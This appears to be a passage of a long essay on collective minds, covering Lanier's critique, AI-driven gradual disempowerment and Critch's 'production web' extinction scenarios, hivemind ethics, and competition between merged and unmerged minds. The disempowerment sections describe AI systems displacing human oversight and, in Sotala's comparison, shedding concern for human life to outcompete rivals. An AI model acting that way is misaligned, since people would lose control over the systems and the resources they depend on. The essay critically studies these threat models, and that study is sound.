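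Lanier thought a collective can do better than an individual when it doesn't set its own questions, when its answer can be judged by a simple result, such as a number, and when individuals check the information it relies on. For example, a market can find the price of a product, but somebody has to invent the product. Heylighen expected a collective's power and its members' freedom to grow together, but Lanier wrote that "empowering the collective does not empower individuals", and that the reverse is true.

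Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales replied that neither he nor any prominent Wikipedian he knew of had faith in collectives, and that individuals using their own judgement write the articles. Howard Rheingold, who writes about online communities, objected that people choose freely to take part in collective action, whereas collectivism involves coercion. That is a fair complaint about the essay's title, but less of an answer to the worry about staying out, since people in the model also choose freely at every step. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff was more sympathetic in *Response to Jaron Lanier's Digital Maoism* (2006). He read the essay as a plea for individuals to guide the growth of the group mind, and warned that a badly developed one might decide that any of us was a threat to it.

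Two decades later, Wikipedia has produced nothing like Maoism, and Lanier's remarks about money seem to have held up better than his remarks about encyclopedias. He had observed that sites that collect other people's work get richer than the people who did it. In a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, he argued that people who believe in a global mind forget that human beings supplied everything in it, and so see no reason to pay them. The owners of the big computing centres would then collect the gains, and musicians and investigative journalists would be among the first to lose their income. AI companies have since trained chatbots on enormous amounts of writing that people put online, mostly without paying the writers.

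### Institutions that no longer need people

Lanier's contributors were unpaid, but the system still depended on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if people were no longer needed. It discusses AI in the economy, culture and the state. The paper doesn't treat these as parts of a global brain, but all three take in information and reach decisions through people and computers together, and it describes how people's share in those decisions could shrink towards nothing.

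Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societies serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Societies also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey, so a society that treats its members too badly eventually fails. They think we underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

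People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make what people want. Consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of the US economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most wages would stop, and firms would have less reason to make things for people. No firm could easily refuse to take part, since one that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. Expectations would speed up the change, because someone who expects machines to take over a skill has little reason to spend years learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use machines.

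That steady 60 per cent poses a difficulty for the argument, because it held through the spread of electricity and the computer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI may eventually do those as well. So the argument works only if AI can replace people in nearly everything. If AI replaced them in half of their tasks, the result might look much like the last century.

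The paper treats cultural ideas and customs as competitors for followers. A custom that ruins the community practising it tends to disappear with that community, which limits how harmful customs can become. Machines that create ideas and pass them to each other would remove this limit, because an ideology could then outlive the people it destroyed. Staying out also becomes harder as AI systems carry more of people's conversation and entertainment, because anyone who avoids the systems misses more of both. Parts of culture might become as hard to take part in without a machine as a court case is without a lawyer.

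This is the most speculative part of the paper. Its main example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in some of them. But Sydney spread mainly through people, who found it entertaining, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that it did little harm.

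The argument has more historical support when applied to states. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, while those funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state funded by taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive to its citizens. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines that don't refuse. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law meant.

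Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these systems would keep each other in order, because influence can do damage as easily as it can help. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages to AI and the government replaces them with a basic income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer needs their taxes. Giving voters more power over the government would make much more depend on what voters believe, and AI systems may by then have a large part in shaping those beliefs.

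In the milder of the paper's two outcomes, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, they can't meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure people need because serving them brings in too little money. Entertainment might stay cheap while food became unaffordable. Humanity could die out this way even if no person or AI system were trying to cause it.

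The step from the first outcome to the second is the weakest in the argument. People can lose influence over a growing economy without going hungry. To starve, they would also have to lose their property, or the power to defend it, and fail to get enough food from the state. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each of these could happen, but they say only that extinction is plausible and do not estimate how likely it is.

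### A process with no one in charge

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had already told this story in more detail in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several actors are powerful and none dominates. In his first version, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't become less competitive. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They dismiss their workers with generous pensions and sell their goods cheaply, so nobody can prove in court that they do any harm. Eventually they use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

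In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end in extinction, because competition pushes each company towards more automation no matter which one goes first. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Persuading or shutting down a single company would likewise achieve little. He suggests reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safer.

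His third version is the bleakest about whether people could simply stop using the network. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, so they leave it running. Meanwhile, countries with strict rules have relaxed them or lost importance.

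Critch wrote all three versions to reach the same ending, so their agreement is not evidence that real events would end that way. He also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards instead of lowering them. In 2024 he still put the chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result at 50 per cent, in addition to the risk from other AI dangers. He thought the last survivors would most probably die between 2040 and 2050. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate, but it is one researcher's personal judgement, and its precision should not give it extra weight.

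### Whether people could still stop it

People who had lost their jobs would still have votes, and they might own the machines through shares, pension funds or the state. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership doesn't preserve power when an economy is changing quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to the new entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats remained rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that people would lose power than that they would die.

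The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, which suggests established institutions can survive a government's independence from its taxpayers. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners have the support of everyone who expects to grow old, and that Norway still needs its people to run the country. Neither case shows what would happen if a state could manage without any of its citizens.

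Laws can solve the problem that individuals in the model cannot, because they apply to everyone at once. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. A teenager who might not have dared to leave alone now has fewer friends still on the platforms. Such a law applies to only one country, but giving up TikTok does not make that country poorer or weaker than its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI in business and defence to be much harder to sustain, since a country that accepted them alone could fall behind.

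*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a danger that no single system causes. Much of the work of managing it would therefore have to happen after AI systems are in use, through steering how society adopts them and making sure that people's needs are met. This approach is sensible, but it has the same problem as basic income. A state that feeds everybody relieves hunger but makes people more dependent on it, so they would also need some power over the state that didn't depend on their labour.

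Another objection is that even if companies were automated as Critch describes, they would not let their shareholders die if their software did what the shareholders wanted. If the shareholders were running out of drinking water, the software would warn them and buy water. Keeping people alive would take only a small part of a very productive economy, so a company that paid for it would hardly fall behind. If this is right, the companies kill people only because their software was badly designed. Critch's story gives some support for this, because the companies' true objectives in it are opaque products of their training.

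Defenders of the story reply that the owners might tell loyal software to stop consulting them. Every consultation takes time, and a board that is losing to faster competitors may ask for fewer, even after the software has warned it of the danger. All the boards might want everyone to slow down but be unable to agree to do so. This explains how companies could drift away from what their owners want, but it explains less well why the owners would accept this once their own lives were at stake, unless by then they could no longer change course.

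History also offers some comfort, because most countries extended the vote during the same centuries in which people came to depend on markets and states. Few people could now grow their own food. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that markets and states also depended on people. Railways, for example, needed drivers, who could strike. This is a good reply if machines take over practically all work. If some essential jobs still required people, those workers could halt a great deal by striking, although it is less certain that they would use this power on behalf of everyone else.

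In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, such as public anger or organised resistance. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He adds that beliefs can bring about events. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise change what happens well before AI can do what people fear.

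The model of joining supports him on this point. When nobody has joined and everyone is alike, people will do whatever they expect most others to do. A campaign that changed what people expected could therefore prevent the slide, at least before membership reached 55 per cent. Jedlička overstates his case when he concludes that gradual scenarios are rather unlikely, because people could resist and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Resistance could also turn into the kind of major conflict that Jedlička says these scenarios ignore.

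Much then depends on when people start to object. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines take over the last tasks. If that is roughly right, most people would have little reason to object during the years when a strike could still stop the machines.

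## The view that merging minds could be worth the loss of individuality

Heylighen and his critics disagree about whether a global brain would leave people free, but they all want people to remain individuals. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, questions that assumption, arguing that dissolving into a larger mind could be a good way to live, even for someone who was free to stay out.

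To set coercion aside, they imagine that a collective like the Borg reaches Earth tomorrow. It has absorbed countless cultures, but it allows for human individualism and lets each person choose whether to join. They consider the question practical because they think people are already moving towards closer union and that technology will sooner or later make a complete merger possible. They concentrate on complete merger, the hivemind in the narrow sense. They conclude that merging is one desirable future among several, but don't claim it is the best.

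### Rational and phenomenological unity

Minds could join in two ways. A group has rational unity when its members share beliefs, aims and deliberation so closely that the group acts as a single rational agent. It has phenomenological unity when its members share experiences, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. A surgical team has a good deal of rational unity even though the surgeons don't feel each other's pain. Two people who somehow felt the same toothache could still disagree about going to the dentist.

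Both kinds of unity come in degrees, depending on how much people share and for how long. Numbers don't matter, since two people are enough for a hivemind society as Danaher and Petersen define it. Going by their remarks on familiar groups, one could place four cases roughly like this:

| Group | Rational unity | Phenomenological unity |
|---|---|---|
| A couple | Often high, and for years at a time | Low, since each knows the other's feelings only from outside |
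| A company | Fairly high in matters of business | Almost none |
| Today's internet users | Low overall, higher in small groups that coordinate online | Slight, through shared photos and videos |
| The Borg | Nearly complete | Nearly complete |

Quarrels don't rule a couple out as a hivemind, because a single person has conflicting wishes too. The entry for internet users may overstate how much experience they share. Danaher and Petersen count posting photos and videos as a step towards shared experience, but two people who look at the same picture still have two experiences of it. The internet has helped people coordinate but has done much less to make them feel the same thing. If people are drifting towards a hivemind, they are doing so mainly through coordination, and going far towards shared experience would require direct links between brains.

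### The argument from moral change

Before claiming that a hivemind would be good, Danaher and Petersen try to show that we should at least consider it:

1. If moral norms change dramatically over time and between cultures, we should be open to the possibility that ours are wrong, and willing to experiment with others.
2. Moral norms do change dramatically.
3. So we should be open to the possibility that ours are wrong, and willing to experiment.
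4. The individualism of Western liberal societies is one of our current norms.
5. So we should be open to alternatives to individualism.

They support the second premise by pointing out that a white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture and denied women the legal rights that men had. For the fourth, they note that early Greek societies put the family and the state before the individual, and that many Buddhists deny that there is a self.

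The argument is valid and its premises are reasonable, but it establishes little, because someone can be open to an idea and still reject it after thinking about it. The historical examples are also evidence for the opposite conclusion. Slavery lost its defenders largely because people came to see slaves as individuals with claims of their own, and women gained rights in a similar way. Judging by the last 250 years, moral mistakes have come more often from too little concern for individuals than from too much.

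The willingness to experiment is a bigger demand. People learn from an experiment by comparing their situation before and after, and nobody could make that comparison after a merger that left no separate person. So the argument supports trying forms of union that people can leave, but not the complete merger that the paper is mostly about.

### Four goods that a merged mind might offer

Danaher and Petersen accept that open-mindedness needs standards, so they judge the hivemind by things people already value. They don't try to show that it would require no sacrifice, since things people value can also require it, as a devoted parent may give up part of a career.

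They first argue that merging minds would allow greater intimacy, since even lovers know each other only from the outside and shared experience would remove that barrier. One might object that intimacy takes two people. They reply that members of a looser hivemind would keep some individuality, and that even a complete merger would only fulfill what people already want when they try to learn what someone is really like. The first reply is good, but it doesn't defend a complete merger. The second is mistaken, because wanting to be closer to someone doesn't imply that complete merger would be best. Danaher had seen the difficulty himself in *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, where he wrote that if there is only one experiencer, there is no sharing.

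The next good is solving problems. People survive because they inherit tools and techniques that no individual could have invented, and modern research needs large teams, some of which write papers that no single member fully understands. Danaher and Petersen infer that keeping our present standard of living will require more and more rational unity, perhaps enough to count as a hivemind. They add that finding a cure for cancer matters much more than who finds it. That is surely right, but research teams already find cures while their members disagree and lead separate lives. The need to solve problems is therefore a reason to coordinate better, but not to share experiences. If Heylighen is right that groups solve problems better when their members approach them differently, it may even be a reason against making people think alike.

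The argument from meaning draws on the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan. According to the usual secular theories, a life has meaning if it contains satisfaction, achieves something of objective value, or does both. Le Bihan argues that none of these requires a separate self, so a collective could have a meaningful life too. Robert Nozick thought that people find meaning by going beyond their own limits, and joining a hivemind would do that. Danaher and Petersen also suggest that members could take part in a much longer life, as companies outlive their founders. But a company's survival doesn't keep its founders alive, and elsewhere in their paper Danaher and Petersen compare complete merger with suicide, so merging seems a poor remedy for the fear of death.

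### Impartiality when there are no others

The remaining good is impartiality, for which Danaher and Petersen rely on Derek Parfit. He held that a person's identity over time consists only of overlapping memories, intentions and other mental states. He reported that he felt less shut up in himself and closer to other people when he came to believe this. A hivemind would go further by removing the distinction between oneself and others, which Danaher and Petersen call "a perfected form of impartial altruism". They admit that individualism is also a source of virtues such as courage and charity.

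It is hard to see who would benefit from this altruism, since a single mind that looks after all its parts is only being prudent. A defender could drop the word "altruism" and argue that the result is what matters, because no pain would go unnoticed just because it was somebody else's. That would be a real gain inside the hivemind. But Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) point out in *Merging Minds* that a collective mind could itself be selfish and partial. Two merged people, for example, might care no more about their neighbours than any other couple does.

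Only a merger of everyone would leave no outsiders to neglect. In *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind* (2020), an essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Sirois writes that such a mind would be "utterly alone" and that morality might then no longer exist or apply. If so, a universal merger would make impartiality pointless.

Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit was wrong to conclude from his account of identity that what the philosopher John Rawls called "the separateness of persons" has little moral importance. It is reasonable for people to accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a month of it later, because the same person has both the pain and the relief. That reason does not apply to hurting one person to relieve someone else.

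This objection would not apply to a complete merger, since the same subject would bear the pain and enjoy the relief. It would still apply to a partial merger, whose members would suffer separately. A collective that already regarded them as its parts could then sacrifice some of them without believing it had done wrong. Danaher and Petersen recommend partial mergers as the cautious way to begin.

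### Objections from biology and history

They answer three objections at length. The first is that people can't simply give up individualism. Christine Korsgaard argued that a body can only do one thing at a time, so the motives inside it have to be combined into a common plan. She concluded that we must think of ourselves as single agents, whatever the metaphysics of personal identity. Tim Christie added a biological argument in a 2009 paper, "Natural Separateness". Each human being is a separate organism with a separate history and can plan for their own future. He thought any morality fit for human beings had to respect these facts, even if Parfit was right that identity is not a deep fact.

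Christie tested this by imagining creatures without such separateness, in two thought experiments that Philosophical Disquisitions quotes at length. In the first, when two unattached "mergers" come close, they shake hands by reflex and their hands fuse for several years. Both feel a tickle or a cut in the shared hand, but each keeps their own desires. A merger can keep a promise only if the partner goes along, and nobody can imprison a guilty merger without also imprisoning an innocent partner. The second species, the "collective", has bodies like ours but one common mind. When one member wins the lottery, all of them feel the elation. Christie found it hard to imagine what their morality would be like, and took this as evidence that separateness matters a great deal to ours.

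Danaher wondered whether this begs the question, because Parfit might say that a truly important moral fact would be the same for every possible creature. He also thought the mergers were less strange than they seem, because conjoined twins already live in a similar way.

Danaher and Petersen make four replies to Korsgaard and Christie. Human culture already resembles a hive, in that people build things that none of them could survey as a whole. Some people, including Parfit and the philosopher Galen Strawson, have no strong sense of being one lasting self. Korsgaard and Christie accept that their arguments depend on present technology. And a hivemind might count as a larger individual, in which case the values of individualism would survive in it.

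The point about technology is strong, because Christie's description of what a merger would change does not by itself show that people should avoid it. The example of Strawson is weaker. He experiences his life as a succession of short-lived selves, so he lacks a sense of unity over time, but at any given moment he is still separate from other people. A hivemind would remove that separation. The freedom of the larger individual would also do little to make up for the freedom its members had lost.

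The second objection is that when communist regimes put the group before the individual, millions of people suffered and died. Danaher and Petersen answer that communists wanted to end capitalism and bring about equality and freedom, and that nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state, so neither was trying to form a group mind. These regimes accepted sacrifices because they believed they were on the way to utopia, but nobody has to think of a hivemind as utopia. Even if the comparison holds, the attempts may have failed because it was technically impossible for people to stop being individuals.

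This last suggestion should worry its supporters. If people's stubborn individuality defeated those regimes, it also protected their subjects, and technology that removed it would help the next regime as much as it would help a voluntary hivemind. The authors insist that nobody should impose the ideal by force, so much depends on whether requiring consent is an adequate safeguard.

### Consenting to disappear

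The third objection is that consent makes no sense here. One version holds that consent belongs to an individualist morality, so a convinced supporter of the hivemind has no reason to value it. Danaher and Petersen reply that many of us still live in an individualist world and should respect its rules while we leave it. Consent may no longer matter in a complete hivemind, but it still would in the intermediate stages, "even if only for legacy reasons".

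The other version of the objection is that nobody can validly agree to join a hivemind, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Defenders of merging reply that slavery is tragic because slaves keep their sense of self but lose their freedom. They argue that hivemind members who keep enough individuality should be free to withdraw. If joining dissolves the individual, they compare it instead to euthanasia or suicide, and argue that anyone who thinks a person can rationally agree to die for something of much greater value should accept that a person can agree to merge. They add that parts of the person, including some of their capacity for experience, would continue in the hivemind, which may make joining easier to justify than suicide.

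The comparison with euthanasia answers the objection that consent to merging is impossible, since people consent to things they won't survive, but it doesn't show that the consent would be well informed. Patients who ask to die because they are suffering know the life they are giving up and expect nothing in its place, whereas people who joined a hivemind would give up a life that might be going well for one they couldn't imagine. A note in Danaher and Nyholm's *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021) raises the possibility that merging is a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for an experience that nobody can rationally evaluate before having it. Zohny and Savulescu, in *When Two Become One* (2024), add that if merging changes what a person counts as good, it is unclear which values should guide the decision.

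Buddhists who deny the self might say that nobody is lost in a merger because there was no self to lose. An essay in Nautilus notes that people with this view could still want a more intelligent successor to exist. But the view also implies that there is nobody to give consent, so it can hardly support a rule that everyone must consent.

Consent of this kind could make a merger permissible, in that the person who agreed would have no complaint against those who arranged it. But it gives much less reason to think the choice was wise.

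### Many small steps

Danaher and Petersen advise people to try moderate degrees of union before anything irreversible. Their examples begin with a small implanted button that lets a woman at a party silently tell her husband she wants to leave. Later, a grandmother watches a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and later still, people share touch and emotion. They say that values we hold now could justify each stage, even if the last one leaves us somewhere radically different.

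A series of small steps would justify the end result if each step were an improvement by the same standard, because the end would then be better than the beginning by that standard. But a step can be acceptable without being an improvement. Someone might give up a little privacy ten times, finding each loss too small to matter, and then have none left. The earlier steps can also change the person's standard, so that by the tenth they may no longer hold the value that would have been a reason to refuse.

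A defender of merging could say that moral progress has always led to futures that some earlier people would have disliked, as a slave owner of 1780 would have disliked the present. But freed slaves had lived in both conditions and could say which was better, whereas nobody could return from a complete merger to make that comparison.

The speed of a merger raises a similar problem. Zohny and Savulescu distinguish psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or keeping an intention, from continuity, which is a chain of such links. They think a sudden merger would break connectedness and be a kind of death, but the original identities might persist through a gradual one.

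Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person loses 3 per cent of their remaining original memories, aims and traits in each month of merging, and never regains them. About 69 per cent would remain after a year (0.97^12), and less than 3 per cent after ten years (0.97^120). The person would hardly notice the change in any single month, but after ten years they would have almost no direct connection to the person they were at the start.

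Losing one's individuality in a slow merger need not be a death, because growing up changes a person in a similar way. A woman of 70 shares few memories or wishes with the girl she was at seven, and we do not mourn the girl. But the woman is still an individual who can regret how she turned out. A slow merger might leave no individual who could regret it, so going slowly protects people only if they can stop partway.

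### Desires without a clear owner

Nobody will end a merger of minds unless they want to. Lyreskog and colleagues are especially concerned about brain links that give a person new desires or intentions whose source is unclear. Someone in such a network might want to stay because another member wants it.

Zohny and Savulescu give an example that involves no exotic technology. Sarah and her partner wear electrodes that pass simple messages between them, and they use mild electrical stimulation to lift each other's moods. Whenever Sarah begins to doubt the relationship, her partner secretly applies stimulation that strengthens her attachment and makes her less inclined to take risks. She thinks her feelings have changed on their own. Zohny and Savulescu point out that the law could require such devices to show users exactly how they are being used, which would leave better evidence than most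 coercive relationships do. However, this evidence would help Sarah only while she remained a separate person who could read it and object.

Blame becomes harder to assign for the same reason. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people act together only if each of them intends the joint action and all of them know this. Linked minds might not meet this condition. In one experiment, monkeys with linked brains steered a marker together without knowing the others existed. Lyreskog adds in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that human participants may not know each other's goals, or even whether they are working with a person or a computer.

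Suppose two people merge, commit a fraud and then disconnect. They might be responsible as a group or individually. Perhaps nobody is responsible, because the mind that committed the fraud no longer exists. Lyreskog and colleagues don't settle the question, but they suggest that the answer should depend on whether the merger is reversible. If the members can separate, a court could hold responsible those who intended or could have foreseen the result, and acquit anyone who joined after the decision. If they can't, it would have to treat the whole as one individual.

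The proposal works well for people who merge in order to commit a crime. It is less helpful when the intention first forms after the minds are linked, because nobody had it beforehand and few could have foreseen it. If the merger is permanent, any punishment would also fall on members who joined later, so Christie's problem of the innocent partner in prison would return.

### Whether people could leave

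Zohny and Savulescu see no reason why anyone should have to keep sharing their experiences, so separation may be justified if one partner wants a "divorce". They think ordinary medical ethics can handle most such cases, as long as there is a patient with identifiable interests.

Zohny and Savulescu are less confident about people whom the merger has changed. Before merging, someone could sign an advance directive, which tells others what to do if the signer can no longer decide. It might order disconnection if the merger altered certain core values, but the changed person might not want to be disconnected. Similarly, a patient with Parkinson's disease might agree to brain stimulation on condition that it preserves her personality, then come to like her new personality and refuse an adjustment that might restore the old one. They conclude that advance directives are not well suited to such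 cases.

A link that switched itself off at regular intervals might be better, because the separate people could then decide whether to merge again. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a similar case in which two people form one mind for most of the week and become separate again for a few hours. The merged mind wants antidepressants, but the original people do not. Zohny and Savulescu count three parties, each with a claim to autonomy.

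If that count is correct, leaving for good would end the third party's existence. If the merged mind is a person, then the members' right to leave is a right to end someone's life. If it is not a person, its members may leave whenever they like, but they have not created the greater being that was supposed to make the loss of individuality worthwhile. Danaher and Petersen say that members with enough individuality should be free to withdraw, but they do not discuss what objections the hivemind could raise.

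Sirois doubts that a right to leave would last. People inside a hivemind would keep control of themselves only if the collective wanted them to, which he thinks amounts to having no control. He believes that anyone who wanted to remain an individual would eventually have to reject the connection altogether, and that people are very unlikely to do so. His evidence is thin. It is mostly reposting, photo filters and Twitter mobs, and the victims of a mob know that they disagree with it. But he has a point that members would have to secure the right to leave before they merged, because afterwards they might not want it.

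## The view that people outside the collective would be outcompeted or eliminated

A right to stay out of a collective mind, or to leave it, helps people only if they can make a living outside. The most pessimistic view is that they would soon be unable to do so. Some who hold this view expect merged minds to crowd out separate people through ordinary economic competition, while others expect slavery or war.

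### Minds that do not mind merging

Sotala and Valpola (2012) made the economic case for this view in *Coalescing Minds*. They imagine linking brains so closely that each member can consciously recall whatever the others know. The members might be living people with an exocortex, or uploads, which are human minds run as software.

They give several reasons why such a mind would do well. An economist joined to a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. People in ordinary groups have their own aims and are tempted to leave the work to others, but a fully merged mind would have no separate members to shirk. In an earlier mailing-list post, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009), Sotala had compared the advantage to that of a good airliner crew. The pilots all hear the same radio message, so one can start changing altitude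 before the captain has finished the conversation, and another can supply a word the captain missed. Linked uploads could share everything they know in this way, and copies of one person would find it easiest, because they could trust each other as much as they trust themselves.

Among living people, success at work does little to spread a trait. A top lawyer may have fewer children than someone on the minimum wage, and children often reject their parents' values. An upload with money, however, could rent computing power and copy itself, or an employer could pay to copy it. The copy would be an adult from the start, with the same skills and preferences. If the best worker in a profession were a tenth of a per cent better than the runner-up, and didn't mind being copied, employers might make millions of copies of the best worker and none of the runner-up. Sotala and Valpola conclude that if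 merging makes minds more productive, minds that don't care about preserving their identity will multiply in the same way and may come to dominate.

But copying alone produces that enormous advantage. An individualist who liked being copied would benefit just as much as a mind that wanted to merge. Two merged minds also need roughly as much hardware as two separate ones, so merging gives them an advantage only if they earn more together than they would apart. Sotala and Valpola give reasons why they might not. Two communists could merge and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or an enemy could sabotage the collective by sending in a deliberately flawed mind. If people could copy memories without merging, someone might also acquire the physicist's knowledge and remain an individual. They conclude only that merged minds could possibly outcompete the rest.

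### What competition might strip away

Competition could also destroy what people value without reducing the number of minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard programs that do it better, until nothing conscious is left. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those that spend time on jokes, hobbies or love fall behind.

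In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) considers the first scenario and compares competition between AI systems to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. In the 1960s, Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus into a test tube with everything it needed to replicate, and kept moving samples to fresh tubes. Shorter strands replicated faster, so by the 74th transfer the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length and could no longer infect a cell. Sotala fears that AI systems could likewise gain an advantage by dropping any concern for human life and property.

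The strands could shrink because Spiegelman supplied everything the lost genes had provided. Competition therefore removes different things under different conditions, and minds, unlike RNA strands, can change their conditions. A legislature can limit working hours, and comedians can earn a living as long as people will pay for comedy. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, could reliably control such competition across the world. But a body with that much power could be the kind of collective that critics of collective minds fear.

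### A shrinking share is not extinction

Small advantages add up quickly. Suppose that merged and unmerged people start in equal numbers and that the merged multiply 1 per cent faster in each period. After t periods there are 1.01^t merged people for every unmerged one, so:

unmerged share = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.01^t)

The unmerged make up 27 per cent of the population after 100 periods and 12 per cent after 200. After 500 periods, the merged outnumber them by 1.01^500, or about 145, to 1, and the unmerged make up about 0.7 per cent. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, 500 periods take 12,500 years. If a period is a week, because the merged are software, they take less than ten years.

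However, the share doesn't measure how many unmerged people are alive. The table starts with a million of each and keeps the same 1 per cent advantage throughout.

| Growth of the unmerged per period | Growth of the merged per period | Unmerged after 500 periods | Merged after 500 periods | Unmerged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.01% | 145 million | 21 billion | 0.7% |
| 0% | 1% | 1 million | 145 million | 0.7% |
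| −1% | −0.01% | 6,600 | 951,000 | 0.7% |

The unmerged have multiplied 145-fold in the top row and might not notice anything wrong, while in the bottom row they are close to dying out. An argument about relative growth applies equally to both cases.

Whether a growing population of merged minds would threaten everyone else depends on whether both need the same resources. Ants outnumber people by about 2.5 million to one but have not pushed us out, because they mostly live on things we don't want. People have wiped out many animals without any hostility towards them, by turning their habitats into fields. Merged minds running as software could compete with people for land, because software needs electricity and the land under a solar farm can't also grow wheat.

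Suppose an unmerged person earns 100 per period and spends 40 on food and shelter. If merged minds bid up the price of these necessities by 1 per cent per period and the person's income stays the same, they become unaffordable after 93 periods. Someone who owned a farm could keep eating from it, and could even get rich by selling part of it, as long as the courts still protected the title. So a shrinking share becomes fatal only if the unmerged can't pay for what they need or somebody takes it by force.

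### Trading with a stronger partner

Economists usually answer the fear that people will be unable to earn a living by citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a merged mind can write 100 reports or, using robots, clean 20 rooms, while an unmerged person can write 1 report or clean 2 rooms. The merged mind could write 5 reports in the time it takes to clean one room. If it gives the person 2 reports for each room they clean, the person gets 4 reports in an hour instead of 1. The merged mind gives up 4 reports and gains the time to write 10. Both are better off, so the merged mind has a reason to employ the person rather than ignore or kill them.

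The principle guarantees a gain from trade, but not a living wage. In this example, the merged mind would never trade more than 5 reports for a cleaned room, so the person can't earn more than 10 reports an hour. If better robots let the merged mind clean 100 rooms an hour, it gives up only 1 report to clean a room, and the person can earn at most 2 an hour. If an hour's food and shelter cost 3 reports, the person could gain from trade and still starve. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that free copying would push wages down towards the cost of running one more upload. A person who needs food and a bedroom might be unable to live on that wage.

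Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals could pull as well as before, but once farmers had tractors, their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. People are in a much better position than horses, mainly because they can own land and shares, vote, and organise. Comparative advantage therefore protects people less than property does, and property rights depend on whoever makes and enforces the laws.

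### Slavery, slaughter and first strikes

Some authors doubt that enhanced people would respect other people's property or lives. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argue that genetic engineering could produce a new human species, whose members would probably regard ordinary people as inferior, "even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might expect this and kill the new humans first. The lawyers consider genocide so predictable that they call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

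Kornienko (2025) notes in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* that many objections to genetic enhancement concern fairness or the relationship between parents and children. Annas and colleagues are unusual in treating enhancement as a danger to the whole species. They drafted a treaty that would ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo, with no exceptions for individual countries, and wanted both acts to become international crimes. They reasoned that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity without asking everyone else, and that a ban would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to try.

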